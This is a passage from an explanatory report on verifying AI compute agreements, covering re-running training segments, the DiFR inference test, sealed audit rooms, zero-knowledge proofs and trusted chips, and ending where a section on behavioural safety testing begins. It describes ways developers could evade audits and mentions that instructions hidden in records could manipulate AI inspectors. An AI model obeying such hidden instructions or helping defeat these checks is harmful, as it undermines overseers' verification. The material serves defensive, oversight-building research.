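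Repeating only the checks that fail takes less compute. If a temporary fault in the auditor's machine makes one re-run in 1,000 fail, an honest segment will fail two independent re-runs only once in a million times. This lowers the chance of a false alarm in the whole audit from 26% to 0.03% and adds an average of 0.3 re-runs. A false segment still fails every time, but so does an honest one if the fault is in the developer's record.

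### Finding the cause

Such faults occur in real training runs. Zhou and colleagues describe a run on about a thousand GPUs at ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, that triggered an alert after more than 3,000 steps. Engineers searched for five days without finding the cause, which was a timing error in one small program. The error corrupted a few rows of numbers when rare patterns of tokens appeared. At the first affected step, the loss differed from that of a correct run by only 0.00001.

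The debugging system OpGuard finds such errors by comparing two runs bit for bit. It first holds constant everything that may legitimately vary, such as the random seeds, the data order and the order in which numbers from different chips are summed. It then takes fingerprints of the numbers that pass between parts of the model and reports the first place where the fingerprints differ. In eight months at ByteDance, it helped engineers diagnose 20 bugs, often within minutes. In a separate mode, it found more than 21 cases in which hardware had silently produced wrong results.

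An auditor can narrow down the cause of a mismatch by repeating the segment on several machines:

| Cause | What the re-runs show |
|---|---|
| Fault in the auditor's machine | Other machines reproduce the record |
| Different software version | The developer's version reproduces the record, and the auditor's does not |
| Timing error in the software | Results vary from one re-run to the next |
| Defective chip at the developer | Only that chip reproduces the record |
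| One-off fault during training | Re-runs agree with one another but not with the record |
| Cheating | Re-runs agree with one another but not with the record |

The last two causes look the same, so a verifier can't tell from re-runs alone whether the developer cheated or was unlucky. The size of the first difference is a better clue. A stray particle typically flips one bit, and the rest of the computation follows correctly from the altered number, whereas secret training on other data changes nearly all the weights at once.

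A developer might disguise a small change as a fault, but would find it hard to do this often. If one-off faults affect one segment in 10,000, an honest developer has only a 0.04% chance of having two or more faulty segments in a sample of 299. A developer who falsified 1% of its segments would have, on average, three falsified segments in a sample of that size.

### Agreeing on the next steps before the first alarm

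To trace a mismatch to its cause, the developer must reveal more checkpoints, data and intermediate results. A guilty developer will call every request excessive, and an innocent one may suspect the auditor of using the mismatch to get at its secrets. The auditor could also keep testing until something else fails. If one check in 1,000 gives a false alarm, another 2,995 checks would have a 95% chance of producing at least one. This is why Cankaya wants rival states to agree in advance on how they will investigate a mismatch.

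Before the provider answers any requests, TAO fixes limits on how much a re-run of each operation may differ, and the provider puts up a deposit. If a challenger's re-run exceeds the limits, the provider divides the computation into parts by a set rule, and the challenger names the first part that differs. They repeat this with that part until only one operation is left. Anyone who misses a deadline loses. The dispute is decided by the theoretical limit where possible, and otherwise a small committee repeats the operation and votes.

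TAO is mainly for models with public weights, so the challenger can repeat everything itself. A frontier developer would want to reveal as little as possible at each stage. An inquiry into a frontier training run could combine the methods above:

1. The auditor repeats the segment on a second machine with the developer's software version. If the result matches, the inquiry ends.
2. The two sides look for the first step that differs, and then for the first operation within it. Until they find it, they exchange only hashes.
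3. The developer reveals the inputs of that one operation to a third party, who repeats it with higher precision or an exact imitation of the chip.
4. If the cause is still unclear, the auditor checks an agreed number of additional segments, and the mismatch counts towards a limit on unexplained failures.

If the limit in the last step were zero, a single hardware fault could cause an honest developer to fail the check. With a higher limit, a developer who falsified only one segment could pass it off as a fault. The agreement should therefore state which differences are too large to count as faults, such as a change to most of the weights in a single step.

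## Checking a sample of the model's outputs

An auditor who has verified how a model's weights were produced still doesn't know whether customers' answers come from those weights. A routing service may have substituted a cheaper model, or an attacker may have altered the answer in transit. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) states that users can't reliably tell from the text alone. An auditor who has the weights can check by re-running a sample of answers. This is much easier than re-running training because each answer depends only on the weights, the request, the settings and some random numbers, so the auditor can check each one separately.

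### How a model picks each token

To write the next token, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a *logit*. The higher the logit, the more probable the token. The software then draws one token at random, usually after discarding very unlikely ones. A setting called the *temperature* controls how random the draw is. At temperature zero, the software always picks the token with the highest logit.

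The random numbers come from a generator that produces the same sequence whenever it starts from the same seed. Most modern inference software adds one of these numbers, the noise, to each logit and picks the token with the highest total:

total = logit + temperature × noise

Suppose the model is about to name a European capital, and the logits are 5.0 for Paris, 4.2 for London and 2.0 for Rome. If these are the only options and the temperature is 1, their probabilities are 67%, 30% and 3%. If the seed gives noise of 0.1, 1.3 and 0.4, the totals are 5.1, 5.5 and 2.4, and the model writes "London" because it has the highest total. With another seed it might write "Paris". The noise follows the Gumbel distribution, which makes each token's chance of having the highest total equal to its probability.

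Anyone who repeats the calculation with the same weights, request and seed should also get "London". Chips round differently, so the auditor's logit for London might be 4.19 instead of 4.2, but London still has the highest total. Rounding changes the token only when the two highest totals are almost equal.

### Scoring the difference

Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, built a test on this. The auditor runs the request and the finished answer through the model in one go, which gives the logits at every position. This is typically three to five times as fast as writing the answer, because the model doesn't have to wait for one token before it can process the next. The auditor then adds the noise from the seed and calculates, for each token,

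gap = highest total − total of the token in the answer

In the example, the gap is 0 if the answer contains "London", 0.4 if it contains "Paris" and 3.1 if it contains "Rome". The auditor averages the gaps over many tokens, capping very large gaps so that one odd token can't dominate the result. If the average is higher than honest runs would produce, the answers fail the check.

In honest runs, over 98% of the tokens matched exactly, and the rest usually had only two or three candidates. The developer has to use a known sampling procedure and share its seeds, but doesn't need to compute anything extra.

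Karvonen and colleagues tested three models: Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B, with 8 billion weights each, and Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion. Each model answered 2,000 prompts with up to 512 tokens. For honest variation, the team used two types of Nvidia chip, ran the model on one chip or split it across four, and tried a second inference program. They then changed one thing at a time:

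- **4-bit weights:** The model stored its weights with 4 bits each instead of 16, which saves memory but makes the model less accurate.
- **8-bit cache:** The model stored its intermediate results for the text so far with 8 bits instead of 16.
- **Wrong seed:** The random numbers were not the agreed ones.
- **Higher temperature:** The temperature was 1.1 instead of 1.0.

The table shows the results for Qwen3-30B-A3B, the hardest of the three models. The values measure how well the test separated honest answers from altered ones, counting only false-alarm rates below 1%. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect separation.

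| Tokens checked | 4-bit weights | 8-bit cache | Wrong seed | Higher temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.79 | 0.54 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 300 | 0.98 | 0.59 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 0.72 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 3,000 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 10,000 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

The paper's headline result is that 300 tokens are enough to detect 4-bit weights almost perfectly, but this is without a limit on false alarms. With the 1% limit, the auditor needs closer to 1,000. For this model, the test missed the higher temperature entirely, but a few thousand tokens were enough to detect it when the auditor used the same type of chip and the same software as the developer.

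How the auditor combines the gaps also matters. In another experiment, the software picked at random between the model's top two choices for one token in a hundred. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, averaging the gaps did not reveal this fault, but counting only the most extreme gaps revealed it perfectly with 10,000 tokens. Karvonen and colleagues therefore recommend using several such scores together. They did not test swapping in an entirely different model, which should be easier to detect than a compressed copy of the right one.

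The auditor must also decide what counts as the same model. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, the second inference program produced gaps about as large as the 8-bit cache did, even without any tampering. The team left that program out of the honest group in their main results. In a real audit, the two sides would have to agree on the permitted software in advance, or an honest developer could fail for using the wrong program.

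### A test of five hosting companies

Many companies host models with public weights, so anyone can re-run their answers. In November 2025, Karvonen and colleagues sent 2,000 prompts to each of five companies that offered Llama 3.1 8B. They set the temperature to zero, so the random seed did not matter, and checked about 500,000 tokens per company.

Groq's answers were close to those of the uncompressed model, and SiliconFlow's resembled those of an 8-bit version, as each company advertised. Answers from Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra differed more. Cerebras and DeepInfra were using an older template for formatting conversations, which probably explains much of the difference. The test detected a departure from the reference set-up, but finding the likely cause, which was harmless, required a manual inspection.

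Tests at temperature zero are good for finding honest mistakes, but they prove little if the company treats those requests differently from ordinary ones. An auditor who suspects cheating therefore has to sample real traffic and needs the random seeds used to generate the outputs.

### Fingerprints of the model's internal state

The same paper offers a more sensitive test. The model computes a long list of internal numbers, called activations, as it writes each token. In modern models this list has at least 4,096 entries. Activations reveal small changes in the model even when the token is the same. The developer multiplies the list by an agreed random matrix, which compresses it to between 1 and 64 numbers, and stores the result as a fingerprint. The auditor does the same during the re-run and measures the distance between the two fingerprints. Random compression roughly preserves distances,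 so a large difference in the activations still shows up in the fingerprints.

For Qwen3-30B-A3B, four tokens were enough to detect 4-bit weights perfectly with fewer than 1% false alarms, and 16 were enough to detect the 8-bit cache almost perfectly. The fingerprints don't need shared seeds, but the developer has to change its software to save them. Detecting the 8-bit cache with near certainty took less than half a byte of fingerprints per token in the easier cases and 30 bytes when the two sides used different chips. At those rates, the data centre with 100,000 chips discussed earlier would store about 2.4 to 190 petabytes of fingerprints a year.

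The fingerprints show that the declared model processed the text, but not that the model wrote it. A developer that only wants to save money gains nothing from this, because it would still have to run the full model on the text. A developer with other motives might benefit, so Karvonen and colleagues suggest combining the fingerprints with the token test in critical applications.

Neither test has been tried with speculative decoding, a common technique in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large one accepts or rejects them. Karvonen and colleagues describe how an auditor could handle one version of speculative decoding, as long as the developer records how it chose each token.

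### False alarms cost more than computing

An auditor can use a batch of 10,000 tokens from many customers to check the service as a whole. If the developer sends only a few requests to a different model, the auditor has to score each answer separately, and the sampling formula applies again. If one answer in a million comes from the different model, the auditor has to sample about 3 million answers for a 95% chance of drawing at least one such answer.

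Even a sample of that size is affordable. At 1,000 tokens per answer, it comes to 3 billion tokens. Karvonen and colleagues put the cost of generating text at a few dollars per million tokens, so the whole check would cost around $10,000.

But even if the developer were honest, a test with a 1% false-alarm rate would flag about 30,000 of the 3 million answers, too many for the auditor to investigate by hand. The auditor could re-run them on the type of chip the developer used, where differences that arise without cheating are much smaller. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, the 99.9th percentile of the gap was 4.02 when the chips differed and 0.01 when they were the same.

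With exact matching, an honest answer never fails under the same conditions. In *EigenAI*, the request fixes the model, software version, chip type, driver and seed. The company that runs the model publishes an encrypted copy of the request and answer, with a signed receipt containing their hashes. For a limited time, anyone can ask a few randomly chosen verifiers to repeat the computation. This light audit carries no penalty, but if it finds a discrepancy, a larger committee repeats the computation inside protected processors and votes on whether every byte matches. If the committee votes that the answer doesn't match, the company forfeits its deposit. The scheme assumes that honest verifiers hold at least two thirds of the money at stake.

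A single wrong token is then enough to expose a substitution, whereas DiFR may need thousands of tokens. But both sides must keep their hardware and software identical. DiFR works even when companies use different chips and software, a situation Karvonen and colleagues expect to remain common.

Making inference exactly repeatable slows it down less than it used to. *Zero Mismatch, Simple Async RL* (Shen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a set-up in which the inference program and the training program calculated exactly the same probability for every sampled token of DeepSeek-V4-Flash. This slowed text generation by only 8.7%, much less than the slowdowns reported a year earlier for other repeatable inference software. The aim was to make reinforcement learning more stable, but an auditor could use the same techniques.

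An auditor can also check only part of the computation behind an answer. The developer commits to all the intermediate results in a hash tree, and the auditor opens a few of them along random paths from the answer back to the request. This takes less computation than a full re-run and can distinguish models that work differently, but it gives a weaker guarantee, because a small deviation may lie outside the opened paths.

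### What an auditor can learn without the weights

Frontier developers keep their weights secret, so most outsiders can't re-run the models, but they can compare a service's answers with those from a trusted source. Karvonen and colleagues discuss two such methods, both from 2025.

Model Equality Testing, by Gao, Liang and Guestrin, requires only the model's text outputs. The auditor collects many answers to the same prompts from the service and from the trusted source, and counts how often two answers have the same character or token in the same position. If both sets come from the same model, answers from different sets should resemble each other as much as answers within a set do. The trusted answers could come from a laboratory that holds the weights, or from the service itself, collected on the day the model passed its safety tests. The second option would show whether the model has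 changed since that day, but not whether it was originally the declared model.

The Rank-based Uniformity Test, by Zhu and colleagues, is more demanding. For each prompt, the auditor takes one answer from the service and typically 100 from its own copy of the declared model, then ranks the service's answer among them by the probability the copy assigns to each. If the models are the same, every rank is equally likely, so a cluster of the service's answers at one end indicates that something is different. The test works on a service that returns only text, but because the auditor needs a copy of the model, outsiders can't use it to check a secret one. Even with a copy, Zhu and colleagues could not reliably distinguish 8-bit versions of models from the originals, whereas DiFR could with a few thousand tokens.

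Statistical comparisons are also bad at finding rare substitutions. If only one answer in a hundred comes from another model, the average difference is a hundredth of what it would be if every answer did, and the auditor needs roughly 10,000 times as many answers to detect it despite random variation. An auditor who can score each answer separately needs only about 100 times as many. Statistical comparison can therefore show that a service has switched models for everyone, but it can't establish which model wrote a particular answer.

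### Should verification start with inference?

In late 2026, people who want to make an international slowdown of AI verifiable began to disagree about this question. Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification*, defines inference-only verification as establishing that monitored computers do nothing but run permitted models. This could support a worldwide pause on training. The alternative is to verify training itself, for instance by checking that no run exceeds an agreed number of operations. Lui considers this harder but notes that it would let some training continue. The plan AI 2040, which Lui cites, proposes to verify inference first and training later.

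Supporters argue that inference is simpler to check than training. An auditor can test each answer separately and needs to know only which models are allowed. The methods already work on models with 30 billion weights. Cankaya expects that sampled records of a data centre's traffic could show that it runs only approved models. Amodo wants developers to be able to prove that particular chips serve customers and do no training.

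There is also an economic reason. David (in Somerville) (2026), a blogger who is not a specialist, points out in the summary *Recent work on AI workload verification* that the tools for verifying AI workloads aren't ready yet. A pause agreed today would probably mean shutting data centres down and relying on inspectors and satellites. With working tools, the data centres could reopen and serve customers while training remained banned, so governments would give up much less by agreeing to a pause.

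Hardware could provide some of the protection. MIRI's *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* examines limiting the speed of a data centre's internal network. MIRI built a prototype on AI chips and tested it with both honest and adversarial workloads. Large training runs need chips to exchange far more data than inference does, so a speed limit makes them impractical without anyone having to inspect the model's answers. However, it can't show which model is running.

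Critics object that an inference check is useful only if the agreement bans training outright. If each side may train models up to a certain size or for certain purposes, the check can't show whether they keep to those limits. Lui warns against putting most of the technical and political effort into inference checks, but does not consider them useless.

The other main objection is that much of today's training consists of inference, because reinforcement learning requires the model to write many practice answers. Lambert (2026), in *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs*, shows how quickly this has grown. For DeepSeek R1, released in January 2025, reinforcement learning took about 5% as many chip-hours as the initial training on text. For Beam, a model with 501 billion weights from October 2026, it took at least 1.7 times as many chip-hours as initial training, and the model wrote over 100 million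 practice answers. Lambert also cites estimates by the research firm SemiAnalysis that, between early 2024 and late 2026, the share of Anthropic and OpenAI's combined computing that went into initial training fell from 67% to 7%, while the share for reinforcement learning and other later training rose from 5% to 55%.

A data centre that does only inference could be doing most of the computation for a training run. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* argues that verifying totals, such as the ratio of training to inference, isn't enough for this kind of agreement because they reveal little about compliance. For a similar reason, *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* doubts that existing prototypes would slow training much, although a later edit expresses more hope about re-running outputs.

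Supporters have a good reply to part of this. Reinforcement learning keeps changing the weights, and the practice answers have to come from a fairly recent version, so an approved model with fixed weights would soon be out of date. In the experiments that Shen and colleagues describe, training and answering ran at the same time, and the answers came from versions up to 64 updates old. If the auditor re-runs actual answers on the approved weights, answers from a newer version should fail. But nobody has measured how many updates it takes before a test like DiFR can detect the difference, and a few updates may produce a smaller change than any that Karvonen and colleagues tested.

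Sampled checks would not catch a developer who uses an approved model to write training material for a different one. The answers would pass every check because the approved model wrote them. Ord (2025) observes in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* that the consequences of growing inference depend on whether it serves customers or a training programme inside the company. To tell these apart, an auditor has to know where the answers go.

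Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, would start with that question. Like Dean and Larsen, Lifland wants companies to account for all their computing and outside auditors to verify the figures. Lifland considers these verified accounts necessary for almost any restriction short of switching off the chips, because a company could otherwise do the prohibited work on machines that nobody monitors effectively.

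Even supporters of re-running disagree about how exact it should be. In an online discussion of Cankaya's overview, a commenter argues that making a single model repeatable is feasible, but that requiring it across a fleet of machines would be extremely difficult. Some operations have no repeatable version, and any software update can stop the outputs from matching. The requirement would also slow permitted work as much as forbidden work, giving companies a reason to keep important projects off the monitored machines. The small slowdown that Shen and colleagues report weakens this objection for inference. The objection is stronger for training, where exact repetition remains rare at the frontier.

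Starting with inference checks is reasonable if governments want a complete pause soon, since the tools for them are closer to ready. But if governments later allow limited training, they would need the training checks as well.

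## Checking without revealing the developer's secrets

To re-run a training step or an answer, an auditor needs the model's weights, code and data, which frontier developers keep secret. A government would be even less willing to give any of this to a rival. One solution is to do the re-run in a sealed room at the developer's site and release only the verdict. The other is a *zero-knowledge proof*, which lets the developer show that a result is correct without revealing what went into it.

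### A sealed room with three computers

The simplest version of the room would be a data centre that both sides trust. Shavit suggested this because cryptographic proofs were too inefficient for large training runs, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). According to the Oxford report *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a scheme that includes a mutually verified data centre is possible within a few years if governments make a serious effort.

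But rival states would struggle to find chips they both trust. Cankaya points out that researchers have sabotaged chips by changing only the impurities in the silicon, which is almost impossible to detect even with an electron microscope. Nuclear arms control researchers have tried for three decades to build electronics that both sides trust, and have succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

Cankaya's design therefore puts at least three computers in the room. The developer trusts one, the auditor trusts another and a third party trusts another. The computers come from different supply chains and run different software. The only parts both sides have to trust are simple ones without any logic, such as glass fibre splitters, which they can inspect under a microscope.

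Suppose the auditor holds hashes of a data centre's traffic and randomly draws one that belongs to a chatbot's answer. The check then goes as follows:

1. **Challenge.** The auditor sends its choice into the room over a one-way optical fibre. The sending end has a laser but no light sensor, and the receiving end has a sensor but no laser. The developer watches the fibre for any signal travelling back.
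2. **Opening.** The developer supplies the request, the answer, the weights and the details needed to repeat the rounding, such as the batch size. Splitters give all three computers the same input.
3. **Hash check.** Each computer hashes the recorded traffic and compares the result with the hash that the auditor drew.
4. **Re-run.** Each computer repeats the calculation and compares its result with the recorded answer.
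5. **Screening.** Each computer applies the agreed rules, for instance that the model must be on a list of approved ones.
6. **Cross-check.** The computers compare their verdicts. If they disagree, nothing leaves the room and the two sides investigate.
7. **Disclosure.** If the answer is in order, the auditor might get back only the hash it asked about. If the answer breaks a rule, the auditor learns which hashes are suspicious, but not what the data says.

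Even a verdict this short could carry hidden information, for example in its timing or in slight variations of the light. The developer's equipment therefore converts the light signal into an electrical one, then sends it out as a new light signal at a time that reveals nothing. A splitter returns a copy of the new signal to the auditor's computer, which checks that the developer hasn't changed the verdict.

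A server fast enough to run a large model is too complex for even its owner to secure fully, so each party uses a very simple computer to control a fast server that it doesn't trust. The simple computer sends the server the inputs but withholds the recorded answer. A hacked server therefore can't copy the answer and can pass the check only by doing the calculation.

Arms control has precedents for the room as a whole. A system called CIVET analyses measurements of a nuclear warhead and shows inspectors only whether the warhead passed.

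### What the room would cost and what is missing

Cankaya wants the whole verification system to cost less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, ideally less than 1%, and to take weeks or months to install. The room is still only a design.

The room could be as small as three server racks, because it handles only a sample of the records. That may be enough for checking answers, but re-running training takes much more computing. Peigné and colleagues, whose zero-knowledge design appears below, estimate that a run the size of Meta's largest Llama 3 model would take around 10 million chip-hours. With 100,000 steps, the number they use in an example, each step would take 100 chip-hours. A rack with 72 similar chips would take about six days to re-run a segment of 100 steps, and almost five years to re-run 299 such segments. Re-running 299 single steps would take about 17 days, but the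 developer would have to store or reconstruct the model's state at each one. An auditor of frontier training would therefore need a much larger room or very short segments.

Leaks from the room are also a greater danger than leaks from the data centre around it. At a few kilobits per second, smuggling a frontier model out of a data centre would take too long to be practical. But in the room, the auditor's own programmable machines handle the developer's secrets, and Cankaya warns that leaking even a few bits could matter. For instance, the auditor could program its computer to disagree, so that the missing verdict reveals one bit. The two sides would have to agree on how many such failures to accept, and nobody has worked out a suitable number.

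The three computers must also reach identical results without sharing the same weaknesses, so each has to reproduce the rounding of the developer's chips. Cankaya has done this for a model with 4 billion weights, using software not yet optimised for speed. The computers would run AI inspectors to judge what an answer was used for, and a developer might manipulate these inspectors by hiding instructions in the records.

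It is also unclear how many rooms there should be. With a room in every data centre, secrets would not need to leave the building, but each additional room could leak them. A shared room would be easier to guard, but the developer would have to send its secrets there.

### How a zero-knowledge proof works

With a zero-knowledge proof, the auditor's machines never receive the developer's secrets. The developer writes the computation as a long list of equations between whole numbers, such as one for each multiplication in the model. It commits to all the numbers in an encoded form, and the auditor tests random combinations of the equations. The encoding spreads errors so widely that a single false equation makes nearly all of these tests fail. The developer adds random masks to its replies to hide the numbers from the auditor.

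A proof that covers a whole computation can expose a single false operation, which a random sample of re-runs would probably miss. The auditor can typically check the proof within seconds, but producing it takes the developer far more computing than the original computation did.

The time needed to prove that inference was done correctly has fallen quickly. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) compares the main systems. zkLLM, from 2024, took about 13 minutes on one A100 chip to prove that a model with 13 billion weights had processed 2,048 tokens correctly. The company Attestable has since reached 53 tokens per second for a model with 31 billion weights on one H100, about 20 times as fast per token.

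Sampling makes even the older system practical. Cankaya considers 200,000 chips that answer 17 billion requests a day. Another 100 chips running zkLLM could prove about 11,000 randomly chosen answers a day. If all of them passed, the auditor could be 95% confident that less than 0.028% of that day's answers broke the rules. For a model 100 times as large, Cankaya expects each proof to take ten times as long, because zkLLM's proving time grew only with the square root of model size. If it grew in proportion to size, the same guarantee would take 10,000 chips, equal to 5% of the 200,000 that answer requests.

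These proofs have some gaps. Most systems work with whole numbers, so they prove the output of a slightly different model from the one that ran. In zkLLM, the developer also has to reveal the model's architecture, though not its weights. Flaws in the software can also let a false claim pass. In the version of zkLLM's code that Xia and colleagues tested, proofs still passed after someone had altered the weights, because the program didn't tie the weights to the claim.

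### Why training is harder to prove

A proof of training has to cover the model's predictions, the gradient calculations and the weight updates at every step. In 2023, Garg and colleagues managed this for logistic regression, a simple statistical model. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that a later system, Kaizen, needed about 15 minutes to prove one training step of VGG-11, a small image classifier. VeriLoRA can prove fine-tuning steps on models with up to 13 billion weights, but only for a method that trains a small add-on and leaves the model's own weights unchanged.

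When Xia and colleagues measured VeriLoRA on a model with 7 billion weights, proving a step took 5,000 to 11,000 times as long as the step itself. At that rate, proving a random sample of 299 steps would take as much computing as 1.5 to 3.3 million ordinary steps, which is at least 15 times as much as a whole run of 100,000 steps. Sampling therefore does not make such proofs practical for a run of that length.

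Liang and colleagues avoid this problem by proving how well a model performs instead of how it was trained. The developer commits to the weights, and the auditor then chooses test texts that the developer could not have prepared for. The developer proves the model's score on those texts without revealing the weights. Proving the main operations took 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion weights, and this time does not depend on how long the model was trained. But a model trained on forbidden data could get the same score.

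In ZkAudit, described in the survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), the developer proves once that the committed weights came from training on the committed data. Auditors can later ask questions about the weights or the data. An auditor would want this for a frontier model, but it again requires a proof of training.

### A design for frontier training

Peigné and colleagues published their design in June 2026. It reduces the cost by sampling within each step as well as among steps.

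Before training, the developer commits to its dataset, its starting weights and a private specification. The specification describes the model's layers, the number formats, the order in which the chips add numbers and how they communicate. During training, the developer hashes six intermediate results per layer at every step, and devices on the network hash the traffic between servers. Without these devices, the developer could invent consistent records for a run that never happened.

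The design has three kinds of proof:

- **Genesis proof.** At the start, the auditor picks random examples from the committed dataset. The developer runs one full training step on them and proves that the step followed the specification. This links the specification to a real computation.
- **Step proof.** During or after training, the auditor picks a step and a part of its computation. The developer proves that the recorded result follows from the recorded inputs and, where data passed between servers, that it matches the traffic.
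- **Attestation.** Before training, the developer commits to limits, such as a maximum number of operations. Each step proof then updates a running total and shows that it is still below the limit.

To answer a challenge, the developer repeats the step on its own chips and feeds the intermediate numbers into a public checking program, which runs inside the proof system. The program checks that the numbers match the committed hashes, then recalculates only a random selection of them, including the rounding.

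Earlier systems avoid this selection by using shortcuts for matrix multiplication, which makes up most of a model's work. To test whether A × B = C, for example, one can pick a random list of numbers r and test whether

A × (B × r) = C × r

This check takes far less computation than multiplying the matrices, and a wrong C almost always fails it. But it requires exact arithmetic. AI chips round after each operation, and the two sides of the equation round in different places, so honestly computed results would fail too.

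Peigné and colleagues therefore check individual entries of the result. Each entry is a separate sum of products, which the program can recalculate on its own. By the formula for false segments, if 1% of the entries are wrong, the chance that 4,605 random entries are all correct is

0.99⁴⁶⁰⁵ ≈ 10⁻²⁰

This is the same formula as for false segments, with a much stricter target than 95%. The check protects less well against small changes. One matrix in Peigné and colleagues' example has 2,048 × 16,384 entries, or about 34 million. If the developer altered 1,000 of them, the auditor would have only a 13% chance of noticing, even after picking the right step and the right matrix. Peigné and colleagues acknowledge that for changes to fewer than 1% of entries, they rely on several overlapping checks and have no mathematical guarantee.

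### From 500,000-fold to a few percent

In 2025, Baker and colleagues estimated that zero-knowledge proofs would make training about 500,000 times as expensive. Peigné and colleagues estimate an overhead of roughly 2% to 10% for their new design. Most of the gap is because the first figure is for proving every operation, while the new design proves only a tiny sample.

For a model the size of the largest Llama 3, proving every multiplication in one step would take about 5.5 × 10¹⁸ equations. Checking only the sampled entries takes about 2.6 × 10¹³. Even that would occupy 1,024 chips for seven hours and cost about $14,000, so the auditor can't request it for every step. In the example of a run with 100,000 steps, the auditor asks for:

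- 10 proofs of full steps
- 100 proofs of six consecutive layers
- 500 proofs of one layer
- 10,000 proofs of a single operation

Together, these would cost about $326,000. Most of the overhead comes from preparing the run so that the developer can prove parts of it later:

| Part of the overhead | Share of a $100 million run | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Making training exactly repeatable | 1.6–8.2% | Measured on a model with 7 billion weights and eight chips |
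| Hashing intermediate results | 0.5–1.5% | Estimated |
| Storing recent weights | Under 0.1% | Estimated |
| Proofs | 0.33% | Estimated |

The measured figure may be too low for a frontier run, because large runs usually split single layers across several chips and the measured set-up did not. In separate tests, making the communication between such chips repeatable reduced its speed by 64% to 89%. Peigné and colleagues propose custom software to avoid this slowdown but haven't built it.

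The chip time needed for the proofs depends on how many equations each operation needs and how fast chips can process them. The team hasn't measured either for this design. The estimate for a full step also assumes a batch of only 2,048 tokens. Even the small model Open-1B used 4.7 million tokens per step, so proving a full step for a frontier model could take much more chip time than estimated.

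The design needs little computation, but it also has a low chance of catching rare violations. If a developer falsified a single step out of 100,000, ten full-step proofs would have a 0.01% chance of including it. The less compute-intensive challenges would add some chance of finding it, but each covers only a small part of a step. The design therefore loses the main advantage of a complete zero-knowledge proof over sampled re-runs.

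It works better for checking a limit on the total amount of computation, because exceeding the limit by a lot leaves traces throughout the run. If the model is wider than declared, its weight matrices have the wrong shape. Extra steps produce extra traffic. Extra data leads to batches with examples that are missing from the committed dataset. If the developer trains on α times the declared amount of data, Q random checks of these batches detect it with probability

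1 − α^(−Q)

If the developer used twice as much data as declared, seven checks have a 99% chance of detecting it. If the developer used 10% more, the same chance of detection requires 49 checks. Peigné and colleagues estimate that an audit of the total alone would cost $15,000 to $25,000.

### What the design does not cover yet

Peigné and colleagues expect a deployable proof of concept to take about three years, and they list thirteen open problems. They consider backpropagation, the calculation of the gradients, the riskiest of these. According to their paper, nobody had produced a zero-knowledge proof of backpropagation for a model with even a million weights.

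This is true only of the rounded arithmetic that AI chips use. The paper mentions zkDL, an earlier system that proved training for image networks with tens of millions of weights, and VeriLoRA proves the backward pass of fine-tuning on much larger models. Both convert the model to whole numbers first. Backpropagation is therefore provable in principle, but proving it with the chips' real rounding may take too much computation. If it does, Peigné and colleagues would have to redesign the whole scheme.

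The design doesn't yet cover mixture-of-experts models, reinforcement learning or training at several sites. For mixture-of-experts models, the developer would also have to commit to which subnetworks each token passed through. For reinforcement learning, the developer would have to commit to the random seeds used to generate the practice answers and to the method of scoring those answers. Peigné and colleagues regard these as extensions that would leave the basic design unchanged.

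They begin with the initial training of simpler models partly because they consider initial training the largest part of frontier training. But according to estimates Lambert cites, reinforcement learning and other later training had far overtaken initial training at Anthropic and OpenAI by late 2026. Even a complete version of the present design would therefore not cover most of these companies' training.

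One of the three authors has since received a grant for further theoretical work. The application, Manifund's *Postdoc work on building affordable zero-knowledge protocols* (2026), says that if the project fails, the most likely reason is that it found no method that is both secure and affordable.

### Trusting the chip instead

A third option is to have the chip itself sign a statement of which program it has loaded. Many modern processors and some AI chips can do this, and they offer a protected environment like the one in which Jin and colleagues re-run blocks of fine-tuning. According to *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a report on a meeting of more than 100 researchers and engineers, the signed statement can show that the expected model is running and that nobody has changed the code.

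The auditor has to trust the company that designed the chip, the factory that made it and whoever manages its secret keys. The protection is also weak against a skilled attacker with physical access to the chip, which the developer has because it owns the building. According to *AViD Workshop 2026*, current versions are usually impractical for the most powerful models, whose weights take up several terabytes.

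In *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification*, Ammann and Dalrymple argue for hardware because they consider cryptographic methods "egregiously expensive" for AI. New chips built for verification could have designs that anyone can inspect. But *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* concludes that such chips still need research, and Peigné and colleagues expect them to take six to ten years.

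| Method | What the auditor must trust | Readiness | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sealed room | Its own computer, the optical parts and the guards | Design; some parts are on sale | Target for the whole system: below 10% of the monitored hardware, ideally below 1% |
| Zero-knowledge proof of training | The cryptography, the checking program and the network devices | Design; about three years to a proof of concept | Estimated at 2–10% of training |
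| Existing trusted hardware | The chip's designer, maker and key managers, and its physical protection | On sale, but usually impractical for the largest models | Fine-tuning 11–36% slower across the models that Jin and colleagues tested |
| New verification chips | The chip's design and supply chain | Six to ten years | No estimate |

A regulator may trust a chip company from its own country, and could begin by using existing hardware to check smaller models. Rival states probably could not. For them, Cankaya would start with the sealed room and switch to zero-knowledge proofs if the computation these require falls far enough, since both methods can use the same hashed records.

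## What a sample of behaviour shows about safety

A developer could pass every check described so far and still have built a dangerous model, because none of those checks shows how the model behaves. To find out, the auditor has to give the model tasks and examine what it does.

A single clean result proves less in a test of behaviour than in an exact re-run. A false segment fails every exact re-run, but a model may answer the same request harmlessly 9,999 times and harmfully once.

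### What 10,000 clean tests prove

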